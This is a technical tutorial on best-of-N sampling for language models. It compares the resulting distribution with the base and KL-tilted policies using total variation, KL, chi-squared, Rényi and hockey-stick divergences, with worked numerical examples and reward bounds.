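# Measuring how closely best-of-N sampling preserves a policy's behaviour: total variation and other divergences

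## Best-of-N sampling and the policies it is compared with

Best-of-N sampling is a way of getting better responses from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a scoring model rates each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. Users therefore see high-scoring responses more often than they would if the model wrote only one response per prompt. Measuring how closely best-of-N preserves a model's behaviour means measuring how far its probability distribution over responses is from the distribution used as the standard of comparison.

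A prompt is the text a language model receives, and a response is the whole text it returns. Models generate text with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many different responses, some far likelier than others. A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a language model treated as a probability distribution over whole responses to a given prompt. The *base policy*, written π_ref and called the reference policy in many papers, is the model that generates the N candidates. It is usually a finished or nearly finished model that has already had some fine-tuning. Theoretical work tends to analyse one fixed prompt and average over prompts only at the end, if at all.

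The scores come from a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. The number stands in for what Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call the *true reward*, such as whether a proof is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or how well a reply agrees with human preference. Where a checker can compute the true reward, a system can use it directly to select responses. In most applications no such checker exists, so the system selects responses using a *proxy reward*, the reward model's estimate of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains that developers usually fit the proxy to annotators' preferences between pairs of responses, without anyone observing the true reward.

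A numerical true reward may not exist when the only data are comparisons between responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that comparisons reveal only an ordering of responses, and that any numbers assigned to that ordering depend partly on the model used to fit them. They prefer to judge a policy by its *win rate*, the probability that its response beats a response from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The literature uses both expected reward and win rate, and a guarantee about one does not automatically apply to the other.

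### The algorithm and its uses

For a given prompt and a chosen number N, the procedure has three steps.

1. Draw N responses independently from the base policy.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights or require the probabilities that the model assigned to its responses, so a company that rents a model through a programming interface can use it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt a third-party in-car assistant with feedback from its own users. Generating N responses takes roughly N times as much computation as generating one.

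One use of best-of-N sampling is to choose a model's answer at inference time, whether for a user or a test. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using a learned scoring model and the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples.

The other main use of best-of-N sampling is making training data. According to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-N winners. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) applies the idea to recommender systems. A teacher model writes several rationales for each training example, a frozen scorer measures how much each one helps to predict the right item, and the procedure rejects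 those that do not help. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained Gemma models to imitate the entire best-of-N distribution while drawing only one sample. In such work, the distribution matters as much as any individual winner, because the next model learns it.

### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Run the three steps many times on one prompt, and the returned responses follow a distribution of their own, the *best-of-N policy* π_N. Nobody trains this policy or stores it anywhere, yet its probabilities have an exact formula. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base policy scores at most as high as y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that a single draw scores strictly below y. Then

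π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same score. The highest of the N scores is at most y's score exactly when all N scores are, and since the draws are independent, this happens with probability F(y)^N. Likewise, the highest score is strictly below y's score with probability F⁻(y)^N. The difference between these two probabilities is the probability that the highest score equals y's score, which happens only when y is the winner because no other response has that score. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) proves the formula in much this way. Beirami and colleagues instead replace each draw with a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and use the fact that the largest of N such numbers is below t with probability t^N.

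Real reward models sometimes give several responses the same score, most obviously when the score only marks a response right or wrong. The formula then gives the probability of the whole tied group. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by imposing an arbitrary strict order on tied responses. A system could also pick at random among the tied candidates, which divides the group's probability in proportion to the base probabilities.

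A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose the base policy has only three possible responses to some prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the best-scoring response is also the rarest. A single draw scores at most 0 with probability 0.3, at most 1 with probability 0.9, and at most 2 with certainty. With N = 4 the formula gives:

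- A: 0.3⁴ − 0⁴ = 0.0081
- B: 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.6561 − 0.0081 = 0.6480
- C: 1⁴ − 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.6561 = 0.3439

Best-of-4 selects response A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, and it selects response C if any draw is C. The expected reward is 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.80 under the base policy and 0.648 × 1 + 0.344 × 2 = 1.34 under best-of-4.

The formula also shows how hard best-of-N can push on any one response. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is just the base probability of y, and dividing π_N(y) by it gives the *density ratio*, the factor by which selection has multiplied the response's probability:

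π_N(y) / π_ref(y) = F(y)^(N−1) + F(y)^(N−2) F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(N−1).

The right-hand side has N terms, each at most 1, so best-of-N never multiplies a probability by more than N. For response C the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, close to the upper bound of 4. For A it is 0.027. The sum has no comparable lower bound, so raising N can make a low-scoring response arbitrarily rare.

The probabilities depend only on the order of the scores. If the reward model gave C a score of 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return A, B and C with the same probabilities.

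### The tilted policy

A *target policy* is one whose behaviour the sampling is meant to reproduce. The usual choice is the *tilted policy*, which reweights the base policy by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here r(y) is the score of y, and λ is a positive number called the temperature. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high temperature leaves the base policy almost unchanged, while a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response.

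In the example, with λ = 1, the three weights are 0.3 × e⁰ = 0.300, 0.6 × e¹ = 1.631 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.670, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.112, 0.611 and 0.277. The expected reward is 0.611 × 1 + 0.277 × 2 = 1.16.

| | Score | Base policy | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.300 | 0.008 | 0.112 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.611 |
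| Response C | 2 | 0.100 | 0.344 | 0.277 |
| Expected reward | | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| Win rate against the base | | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The tilted policy owes its standing to the way developers train models on human feedback. A model trained only to maximise reward would end up giving the single top-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective values variety. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximise expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base. (KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.)

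The tilted policy is the exact solution of that problem, and the proof takes one line of algebra, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in full. For any policy q,

E_q[r] − λ KL(q ‖ π_ref) = λ log Z − λ KL(q ‖ π*).

The term λ log Z does not depend on q, so the best q is the one that makes the last term zero, and only π* does that. In the example, log Z is 0.98, so no policy over A, B and C can score above 0.98 on this objective at λ = 1. The base policy, whose penalty is zero, scores 0.80. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

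The tilted policy is much easier to write down than to sample from. The constant Z is a sum over every possible response, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that with a real language model one can only draw responses and score them. This is why it matters whether best-of-N can serve as a substitute that takes less computation. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show that for continuously distributed rewards the two policies coincide only when the rewards follow one special exponential form. One reason they differ, visible in the table, is that best-of-N depends on the ranking of the scores, while the tilted policy depends on their size. Raising C's score from 2 to 10, which changed nothing for best-of-4, would raise C's probability under the tilted policy from 0.277 to 0.999.

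Other targets are possible. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word, where the natural target is the base policy with all cursing responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with an arbitrary policy that has high true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the tilted policy, one tilted by the true reward and one by the proxy. Best-of-N uses only proxy scores, so closeness to the proxy version is evidence of closeness to the true version only if the proxy is good.

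### Drift from the base and distance to a target

"Preserving behaviour" has two meanings here, and papers on best-of-N do not always say which they intend.

A developer who is happy with a model and wants only somewhat better answers may worry that selection will damage something that already works. In this case, preserving behaviour means staying near the base policy. Beirami and colleagues say that a small KL divergence from the base is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its capabilities. The same idea underlies what Aouad and colleagues call a consensus recipe, which is to hold any post-trained policy within a fixed *divergence budget* of the base.

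Suppose the developer has settled on a tilted policy and wants to reproduce it by sampling. Preserving behaviour then means matching that policy, which differs from the base policy on purpose, so a sampler that only reproduced the base policy would fail.

The example shows that a policy can be close to the base policy without being close to the tilted policy. Best-of-1 is the base policy, but it returns C with probability 0.1, compared with 0.277 for the tilted policy. Best-of-4 returns C too often, with probability 0.344, and almost never returns A, which the tilted policy returns about one time in nine. By N = 50 the probability of C is above 0.99, and best-of-N resembles neither policy. Best-of-4 has a higher expected reward than the tilted policy, but that doesn't make it a better imitation, since a policy can gain reward by departing from the target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model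 Alignment* criticizes earlier theory for bounding how far best-of-N drifts from the base without establishing how close it comes to the tilted policy.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between two mistakes a developer can make. The developer can choose a target that does not capture what people want, or choose a good target and approximate it badly. Distance to the target measures only the quality of the approximation.

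A distance is useful in practice because the score is a poor guide to when to stop increasing N. Schweisthal and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the average proxy score kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Developers therefore look for a second measure that bounds how much the model's behaviour can have changed, including in ways nobody thought to test.

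## Total variation and what it guarantees about expected reward

Total variation is the most direct measure of this kind. Pick any set of responses, such as all those that contain a factual error, and compare how much probability two policies P and Q give to it. The *total variation* between the policies, or TV, is the largest gap that any choice of set can produce:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|.

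Identical policies have a TV of 0, and policies with no response in common have a TV of 1. If best-of-N has a TV of 0.05 from the base policy, selection changes the frequency of any yes-or-no property of the responses by at most five percentage points. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) study how many draws a sampler needs to pick one whose distribution is within a given TV of a target distribution.

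### Three definitions of the same number

The definition seems to require a search over every possible set of responses, but a simple sum gives the same answer:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so in going from P to Q, some responses gain as much probability in total as the others lose. The set of responses that gain probability has the largest gap. This gap is the total gain, which is half the sum of the absolute changes.

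In the three-response example, going from the base policy to best-of-4 lowers the probability of response A by 0.292 and raises that of B by 0.048 and C by 0.244, so the TV is 0.292. The two policies differ by this amount on the set {B, C}, which has probability 0.700 under the base policy and 0.992 under best-of-4. Going from the tilted policy to best-of-4 lowers the probability of A by 0.104 and raises that of B by 0.037 and C by 0.067, so the TV is 0.104.

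The remaining definition uses pairs of draws. A *coupling* of two policies is a procedure that produces two responses at once, such that the first has distribution P and the second has distribution Q. The two draws may depend on each other in any way. Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Make both coins land heads with probability 0.5 and both land tails with probability 0.4, and in the remaining 0.1 of cases let the fair coin land tails and the biased one heads. Each coin has the right odds, and they disagree only 10% of the time, which is exactly the TV between them. In general,

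TV(P, Q) = the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve.

The two draws cannot both equal y more often than either policy returns y, so they agree on y with probability at most the smaller of P(y) and Q(y). *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) explains that the best coupling reaches this limit for every response at once. For the base policy and best-of-4, the smaller probabilities are 0.008, 0.600 and 0.100, which add up to 0.708, the probability that the draws agree under this coupling. With the remaining probability of 0.292, the base draw is A and the best-of-4 draw is B or C.

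An obvious coupling for best-of-4 draws four candidates and treats the first as the base policy's response and the highest-scoring one as best-of-4's. These agree when the first candidate has the highest score, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3³ + 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.1 × 1³ = 0.546. They disagree with probability 0.454, well above the TV of 0.292. The disagreement probability under any coupling is an upper bound on TV, and it equals TV when the coupling makes disagreement as rare as possible.

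Total variation (TV) is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the TV between P and R is at most the TV between P and Q plus the TV between Q and R. A developer can therefore bound the total error by adding up the individual errors. If a sampler is within 0.03 of one policy, and that policy is within 0.05 of the intended one, the sampler is within 0.08 of the intended one.

Some authors use a scale twice as large. *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) defines the distance as twice the largest gap, so it runs from 0 to 2. Block and Polyanskiy define TV as the largest gap itself, but the formula they give with that definition equals twice the gap. Anyone copying a bound from one paper into another should check which scale the bound uses.

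### Telling two policies apart from one response

TV also has a meaning as the result of a test. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws one response from the chosen policy, and shows it to a tester who knows both policies exactly. The tester has to name the policy. Any fixed rule amounts to choosing a set S and answering "Q" when the response is in S and "P" when it is not. The probability of a correct answer is

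½ Q(S) + ½ (1 − P(S)) = ½ + ½ (Q(S) − P(S)).

The best choice of S makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best tester is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. No tester can do better, however much computing power it has. *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) cites this limit as a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests.

To tell the base policy from best-of-4, the tester answers "base" on seeing A and "best-of-4" on seeing B or C. The tester is right 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between best-of-4 and the tilted policy, the best tester is right only 55.2% of the time. *Provably Reliable Large-Scale Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses this test to set an accuracy target for an approximate sampler. If the TV between the approximate and exact samplers is at most 2ε, every tester has an error rate of at least ½ − ε.

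These figures are for a single response. With several independent responses, the distance that matters is the TV between the joint distributions of the whole batch, as *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) points out. It can be much larger than the TV for one response, so policies that are hard to tell apart from one response can be easy to tell apart from many. Suppose the tester sees ten responses to the prompt, all from the same policy, and answers "base" if A appears at least once. This rule is right 97.2% of the time when the base policy wrote them and 92.2% of the time when best-of-4 did, or 94.7% on average.

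### The bound on expected reward

Total variation limits how far apart the average rewards of two policies can be. Let r be any reward whose values lie between r_min and r_max. Then

|E_P[r] − E_Q[r]| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we draw one response from P and one from Q, using the coupling that makes them match as often as possible. With probability 1 − TV the two responses are the same, so their rewards are equal. With probability TV they differ, and their rewards are at most r_max − r_min apart. The average difference in reward is therefore at most (r_max − r_min) × TV. This average equals the difference between the two policies' expected rewards, because one response is distributed as P and the other as Q.

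Rewards in the example run from 0 to 2, so the range is 2. Best-of-4's expected reward is 0.536 above the base policy's, and the bound on this difference is 2 × 0.292 = 0.584. It is 0.171 above the tilted policy's, and the bound there is 0.209.

Both gaps fall short of their bounds because of response B. Going from the base policy to best-of-4 moves 0.048 of probability from A to B, where the reward is only 1 higher, while the bound assumes a rise of 2. A reward reaches the bound only if it takes its maximum on every response that gains probability and its minimum on every response that loses it. For example, if a developer keeps the same selection scores but evaluates both policies with a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B and C, the base policy averages 1.400 and best-of-4 averages 1.984. The gap of 0.584 equals the bound, so no smaller multiple of TV could bound the gap for every reward.

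The same selection could also lower the true reward. If the true reward were 2 for A and 0 for B and C, selection would reduce its expected value from 0.600 to 0.016, a loss of 0.584. A small TV from the base policy limits how large such a loss can be, and it limits the possible improvement by the same amount.

If every prompt has the same reward range, averaging the bound over prompts shows that the average gap in expected reward is at most that range times the average TV. The average TV can be low even if the policies' output distributions barely overlap on a few prompts.

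TV also limits how much expected reward a sampler can lose relative to a target policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* measures a sampler by how far its expected true reward falls below that of an optimal policy. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the TV between the sampler and that policy is at most 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.02.

### Equal rewards do not imply similar policies

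A small TV guarantees that expected rewards are close, at least when the reward range is modest, but expected rewards can also be close when the TV is large.

A sampler that chooses at random each time between best-of-2, with probability 0.553, and best-of-3, with probability 0.447, returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.062, 0.712 and 0.226. Its expected reward is 1.164, the same as the tilted policy's. But the tilted policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.112, 0.611 and 0.277, so the TV between the two is 0.101.

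The mixture returns B about ten percentage points too often, and A and C each about five points too rarely. Moving probability from A to B raises the average reward by as much as moving it from C to B lowers it, so the two errors cancel. Best-of-4 is about as far from the tilted policy, with a total variation distance of 0.104, but its errors don't cancel and its expected reward is 0.171 too high. A developer who compared only average rewards would notice that best-of-4 was flawed but would conclude that the mixture imitated the tilted policy perfectly.

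Two policies can have the same expected reward even when the TV between them is at its maximum. Suppose one policy always returns B, and another returns A or C with probability ½ each. Both have an expected reward of 1, but they have no response in common, so their TV is 1. The first always gives a middling answer, while the second gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer the other half.

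| Policies compared | TV | Gap in expected reward | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 and base | 0.292 | 0.536 | 0.584 |
| Best-of-4 and tilted | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.209 |
| Mixture of best-of-2 and best-of-3, and tilted | 0.101 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Always B, and A or C equally often | 1 | 0 | 2 |

### Why the reward has to be bounded

The bound limits the change in expected reward only if the range r_max − r_min is itself limited. If we take any policy and move a small probability ε from a response with reward 0 to a response with reward 1/ε², the TV between the old and new policies is ε, but the expected reward rises by ε × 1/ε² = 1/ε. As ε shrinks, the TV approaches 0 while the difference in expected reward grows without limit. With ε = 0.01, the favoured response has a reward of 10,000 and the expected reward rises by 100; with ε = 0.001, these become 1,000,000 and 1,000.

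Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, considers the assumption of bounded rewards unrealistic. Developers commonly build a reward model by putting a linear layer on top of a language model, and a linear layer's output is unbounded. If responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so the reward does have a maximum and the inequality still holds. But that maximum may be far above any score the developer has seen, and a bound with an enormous or unknown range is of little use. Mroueh instead assumes that very high rewards are sufficiently rare under the base policy.

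Even when rewards are unbounded, the probability that a response scores above 5, or above any other threshold, changes by at most TV, because TV bounds the change in probability of any set of responses. In the example with ε = 0.001, only one response in a thousand changes, and it accounts for the whole increase in the average. A developer can cap scores when evaluating the policies, for example by treating anything above 5 as 5 and anything below −5 as −5. The bound on expected reward then applies with a range of 10, though differences beyond the caps no longer count.

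Win rate avoids the problem because it averages each response's chance of beating a draw from the base policy, and those chances lie between 0 and 1. The win rates of two policies therefore never differ by more than the TV between them. For example, best-of-4's win rate is 0.217 above the base policy's and 0.070 above the tilted policy's, while its TVs from those policies are 0.292 and 0.104. Beirami and colleagues use win rate to study what best-of-N gains for a given KL divergence from the base policy.

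This holds for any source of comparisons, including human judges with inconsistent preferences. However, win rate doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Raising C's reward from 2 to 10 would increase best-of-4's expected reward to 4.09 but leave its win rate unchanged.

### One guarantee for every reward

Total variation (TV) can be defined by the reward-gap bound. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, defines TV as the largest difference between a function's average values under two distributions, taken over all functions with values between 0 and 1. Mroueh's equivalent definition uses rewards between −1 and 1 and takes half the largest gap. TV is therefore the smallest bound on the gap in expected reward that holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1.

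The strongest argument for using total variation is that its bound on the change in expected reward covers rewards nobody has specified or measured, as long as they give every response a value between 0 and 1. An ordinary evaluation covers only the qualities it tests, and the true reward is often something nobody has written down, such as whether an experienced doctor would approve of a piece of advice.

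The guarantee also covers judgements made from partial information. According to the lecture notes *Learning and testing probability distributions*, applying the same procedure to the outputs of two distributions cannot increase the TV between them, even if the procedure is random. For example, a reviewer may read only the last line of each response, or a second language model may give it a noisy grade. In either case, the TV between the two distributions of verdicts is at most the TV between the policies, provided that the judge treats both policies' responses alike and has no other information about which policy produced them.

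The same generality makes the bound loose for most individual rewards. It has to hold even for a reward that is highest on exactly the responses that became more common and lowest on those that became rarer. Few rewards of practical interest match that pattern, and in the mixture example the actual gap was zero where the bound allowed 0.202. A developer who cares about one known reward can average it over responses from each policy, which gives a more precise estimate of the gap for that reward but doesn't show whether anything else changed. A small TV does little to limit very rare harms, since a distance of 0.01 would allow a failure rate to rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

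A published guarantee can be loose for reasons other than its use of TV. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a variant that picks among the N candidates at random, with weights proportional to exp(reward/λ), to approximate the tilted policy. One way to get a reward guarantee is to bound the KL divergence and convert that into a bound on TV with Pinsker's inequality (TV is at most the square root of half the KL). The paper notes that the resulting bound covers every bounded reward but shrinks only like 1/√N. Its direct analysis of the reward used for selection gives a relative error that shrinks like 1/N.

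The conversion from KL causes the slower rate. The direct proof shows that the sampler returns each response with at least N/(N + M) times its target probability, where M depends on λ and the rewards but not on N. Summing the largest possible shortfalls bounds the TV by M/(N + M), which also shrinks like 1/N and holds for every bounded reward. For large N, this contradicts another theorem in the same paper, which gives a lower bound on the TV of a constant times 1/√N. A small example supports the faster rate. With two equally likely responses scored 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the TV from the tilted policy is 0.231 for N = 1, 0.116 for N = 2 and 0.053 for N = 4, roughly halving each time N doubles.

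## Other divergences and what each one detects

TV measures absolute changes in probability, so it doesn't reflect how rare a response was to begin with. Raising one response's probability from 0.500 to 0.501 adds about as much to the TV as raising another's from one in a million to one in a thousand. The density ratio, however, is 1.002 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Several other divergences are averages of some function of this ratio, and they differ mainly in how steeply they penalise large and small values.

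### Averages of a function of the density ratio

Write x for π(y)/π_ref(y), the density ratio of a response y between some policy π and the base policy. An *f-divergence* is the average of a function of x,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[f(x)],

where E_ref averages over base-policy responses and f is a convex function (its graph never bends downwards) with f(1) = 0. The ratio averages to 1 under the base policy, because π's probabilities add up to 1. A convex function's average is at least its value at the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so D_f is never negative. Adding a multiple of x − 1 to f makes no difference, because x − 1 averages to zero.

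| Divergence | f(x) | f(0) | f(2) | f(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ abs(x − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | x log x − x + 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 361.5 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | x − 1 − log x | infinite | 0.31 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 9,801 |
| Hockey-stick, M = 10 | x − 10 if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The last three columns give the penalty, per unit of base probability, when a policy drops a response, doubles its probability, or multiplies it by 100. Chi-squared is by far the most sensitive to large increases, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the only one whose penalty for dropping a response is infinite.

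If π produces a response that the base policy never does, the density ratio is infinite. Block and Polyanskiy handle this by adding the probability of such responses times the limiting slope of f. That slope is infinite for chi-squared and KL(π ‖ π_ref), so both divergences are infinite, while the other three can stay finite. Best-of-N and the tilted policy avoid this problem because they only reweight responses the base policy can produce.

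### The two directions of KL divergence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages log x over the new policy's responses, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages −log x over the base policy's. Suppose the base policy asks a clarifying question in 5% of its responses, and a new policy never does but is otherwise the same. Then KL(π ‖ π_ref) is −log 0.95 = 0.051, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. If the new policy instead inserts an advertisement into 5% of its responses, and the base policy never does, the two values swap.

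Developers who penalise KL in training almost always use KL(π ‖ π_ref). This divergence strongly discourages new behaviour, but a small value is weak evidence that the policy has kept the base policy's less common behaviours. Mroueh calls the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), "forward KL". The two directions hardly differ when the ratio of the policies' probabilities is not extreme for any response. In the three-response example, both are 0.182 between the tilted policy and the base policy.

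### From KL to total variation and expected reward

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), holds for either direction of KL. To prove it, take the set S on which the two policies' probabilities differ most, and record only whether each response is in S. Applying the same procedure to both policies' responses cannot increase an f-divergence, so the KL between the two yes-or-no distributions is at most the original KL. If p and q are the two probabilities of S, it remains to show that

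p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)².

The two sides are equal at q = p. The derivative of the left side minus the right side with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the second factor is never negative, so the difference grows as q moves away from p in either direction. The TV is |p − q|, so KL ≥ 2 TV².

Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 once KL is above 2, and then it says nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality remains informative:

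TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound starts from the sum of √(π(y) π_ref(y)) over all responses. For each response, the product under the root is the smaller probability times the larger one. The smaller ones sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the sum by (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV². The sum is also the average of exp(−½ log x) under π, which by Jensen's inequality is at least exp(−KL/2), so 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL). Bretagnolle–Huber is the tighter bound when KL is above about 1.6, and at KL = 3 it limits TV to 0.975.

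Either inequality leads to a bound on expected reward, but only through the reward's range. Mroueh avoids the range by assuming that the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under the base policy, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, log E_ref[exp(s(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every number s. Then

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof starts from the identity behind the tilted policy, which implies that E_π[r] ≤ λ log Z + λ KL for every temperature λ. Subtracting E_ref[r] and using the sub-Gaussian condition with s = 1/λ bounds the gain by σ²/(2λ) + λ KL. Choosing λ = σ/√(2 KL) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the stated bound. The bound is exact when the reward is normally distributed and the policy shifts only its mean, by m, because the KL is then m²/(2σ²) and the bound equals m.

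Mroueh uses the result to explain why experimenters found that proxy reward rises like √KL, both in trained policies and in best-of-N. Since σ describes the reward under the base policy, a better training algorithm cannot exceed the limit.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

Chi-squared leads to a bound that needs only the reward's variance under the base policy. Because x − 1 averages to zero,

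E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = E_ref[(x − 1)(r − E_ref[r])] ≤ √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) × Var_ref(r)),

where the last step is Cauchy–Schwarz. For the tilted policy in the example, chi-squared is 0.430 and the reward's variance under the base policy is 0.36, so the bound is 0.393. The actual gain is 0.364. The sub-Gaussian bound is 0.604 if we take σ = 1, which is valid for any reward between 0 and 2.

With infinitely many possible responses, chi-squared can be infinite even when KL is finite. If chi-squared is finite, KL must be finite too, because Jensen's inequality gives KL ≤ log(1 + χ²).

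*Rényi divergence* connects the two. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_ref[x^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α never falls as α rises. It tends to KL(π ‖ π_ref) as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and tends to the logarithm of the largest value of the density ratio x = π/π_ref as α goes to infinity. For the tilted policy, these three values are 0.182, 0.358 and 1.018. Higher orders put more weight on the largest ratios. The divergence is infinite whenever the average of x^α under π_ref is infinite, which can happen at a high order even when the divergence is finite at a lower one.

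The matching reward inequality is Hölder's, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz:

E_π[|r|] ≤ (e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α) × (E_ref[|r|^b])^(1/b), with b = α/(α − 1).

A higher order therefore needs a weaker condition on the reward r. At α = 2, the average of r² must be finite, while at α = 11 it is enough for the average of |r|^1.1 to be finite.

### The largest ratio and the hockey-stick divergence

If the density ratio is never above M, then for any set A of responses

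π(A) ≤ M × π_ref(A).

Summing π(y) ≤ M π_ref(y) over all y in A gives π(A) ≤ M π_ref(A). The same argument shows that the average of a nonnegative cost under π is at most M times its average under π_ref. Best-of-N satisfies the first inequality with M = N.

Bounding the maximum ratio gives the strongest protection against rare harms. If a harm has a base probability of one in a million, a TV of 0.1 lets that probability rise to about 10%, and a KL(π ‖ π_ref) of 0.1 lets it rise to about 1.2%. A chi-squared of 0.1 caps it at about 3 in 10,000, which follows from the variance bound with a reward of 1 for harmful responses and 0 otherwise. A maximum ratio of 1.1 caps it at 1.1 in a million.

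The maximum ratio, M, limits how much a response's probability can increase but places little limit on how much it can decrease. A policy can discard a fraction 1 − 1/M of the base policy's probability and scale up the rest by M, so M = 4 allows a TV of 0.75. A single response of negligible probability can also make the maximum enormous or infinite.

The *hockey-stick divergence* E_M allows for such exceptions. It averages the part of the ratio above M, so it totals the probability that π gives to responses in excess of M times their base probability. It's always finite, and for every set A

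π(A) ≤ M × π_ref(A) + E_M(π ‖ π_ref).

By the same reasoning, E_π[r] ≤ M × E_ref[r] + E_M for a reward between 0 and 1. In the example, only response C is more than twice as likely under the tilted policy as under the base, so E_2 is 0.277 − 2 × 0.100 = 0.077. Block and Polyanskiy note that the measure is prominent in differential privacy, the theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. It also helps determine how many samples are needed to imitate a target closely.

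### A tiny KL with an enormous rise in reward

The sub-Gaussian bound fails badly when very high rewards are not rare enough. Suppose the base policy earns a reward of at least t with probability t^(−a), where a is above 1 so that the average is finite. Let a new policy draw, with probability t^(−1/2), from the base policy's responses that score at least t, and otherwise from the base policy as usual.

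The average reward rises by at least t^(−1/2) × (t − E_ref[r]), which grows like √t. A policy that draws only from the top responses has a density ratio of t^a on all of them, so its KL from the base is a log t. KL is convex, so mixing this policy into the base with weight t^(−1/2) gives a KL of at most t^(−1/2) × a log t, which tends to zero as t grows because √t outgrows log t.

Here are the values for a = 3 and a minimum reward of 1, which give the reward a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75 under the base policy:

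| t | TV | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Chi-squared | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.220 | 10⁸ | 150 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.034 | 10¹² | 1,500 |
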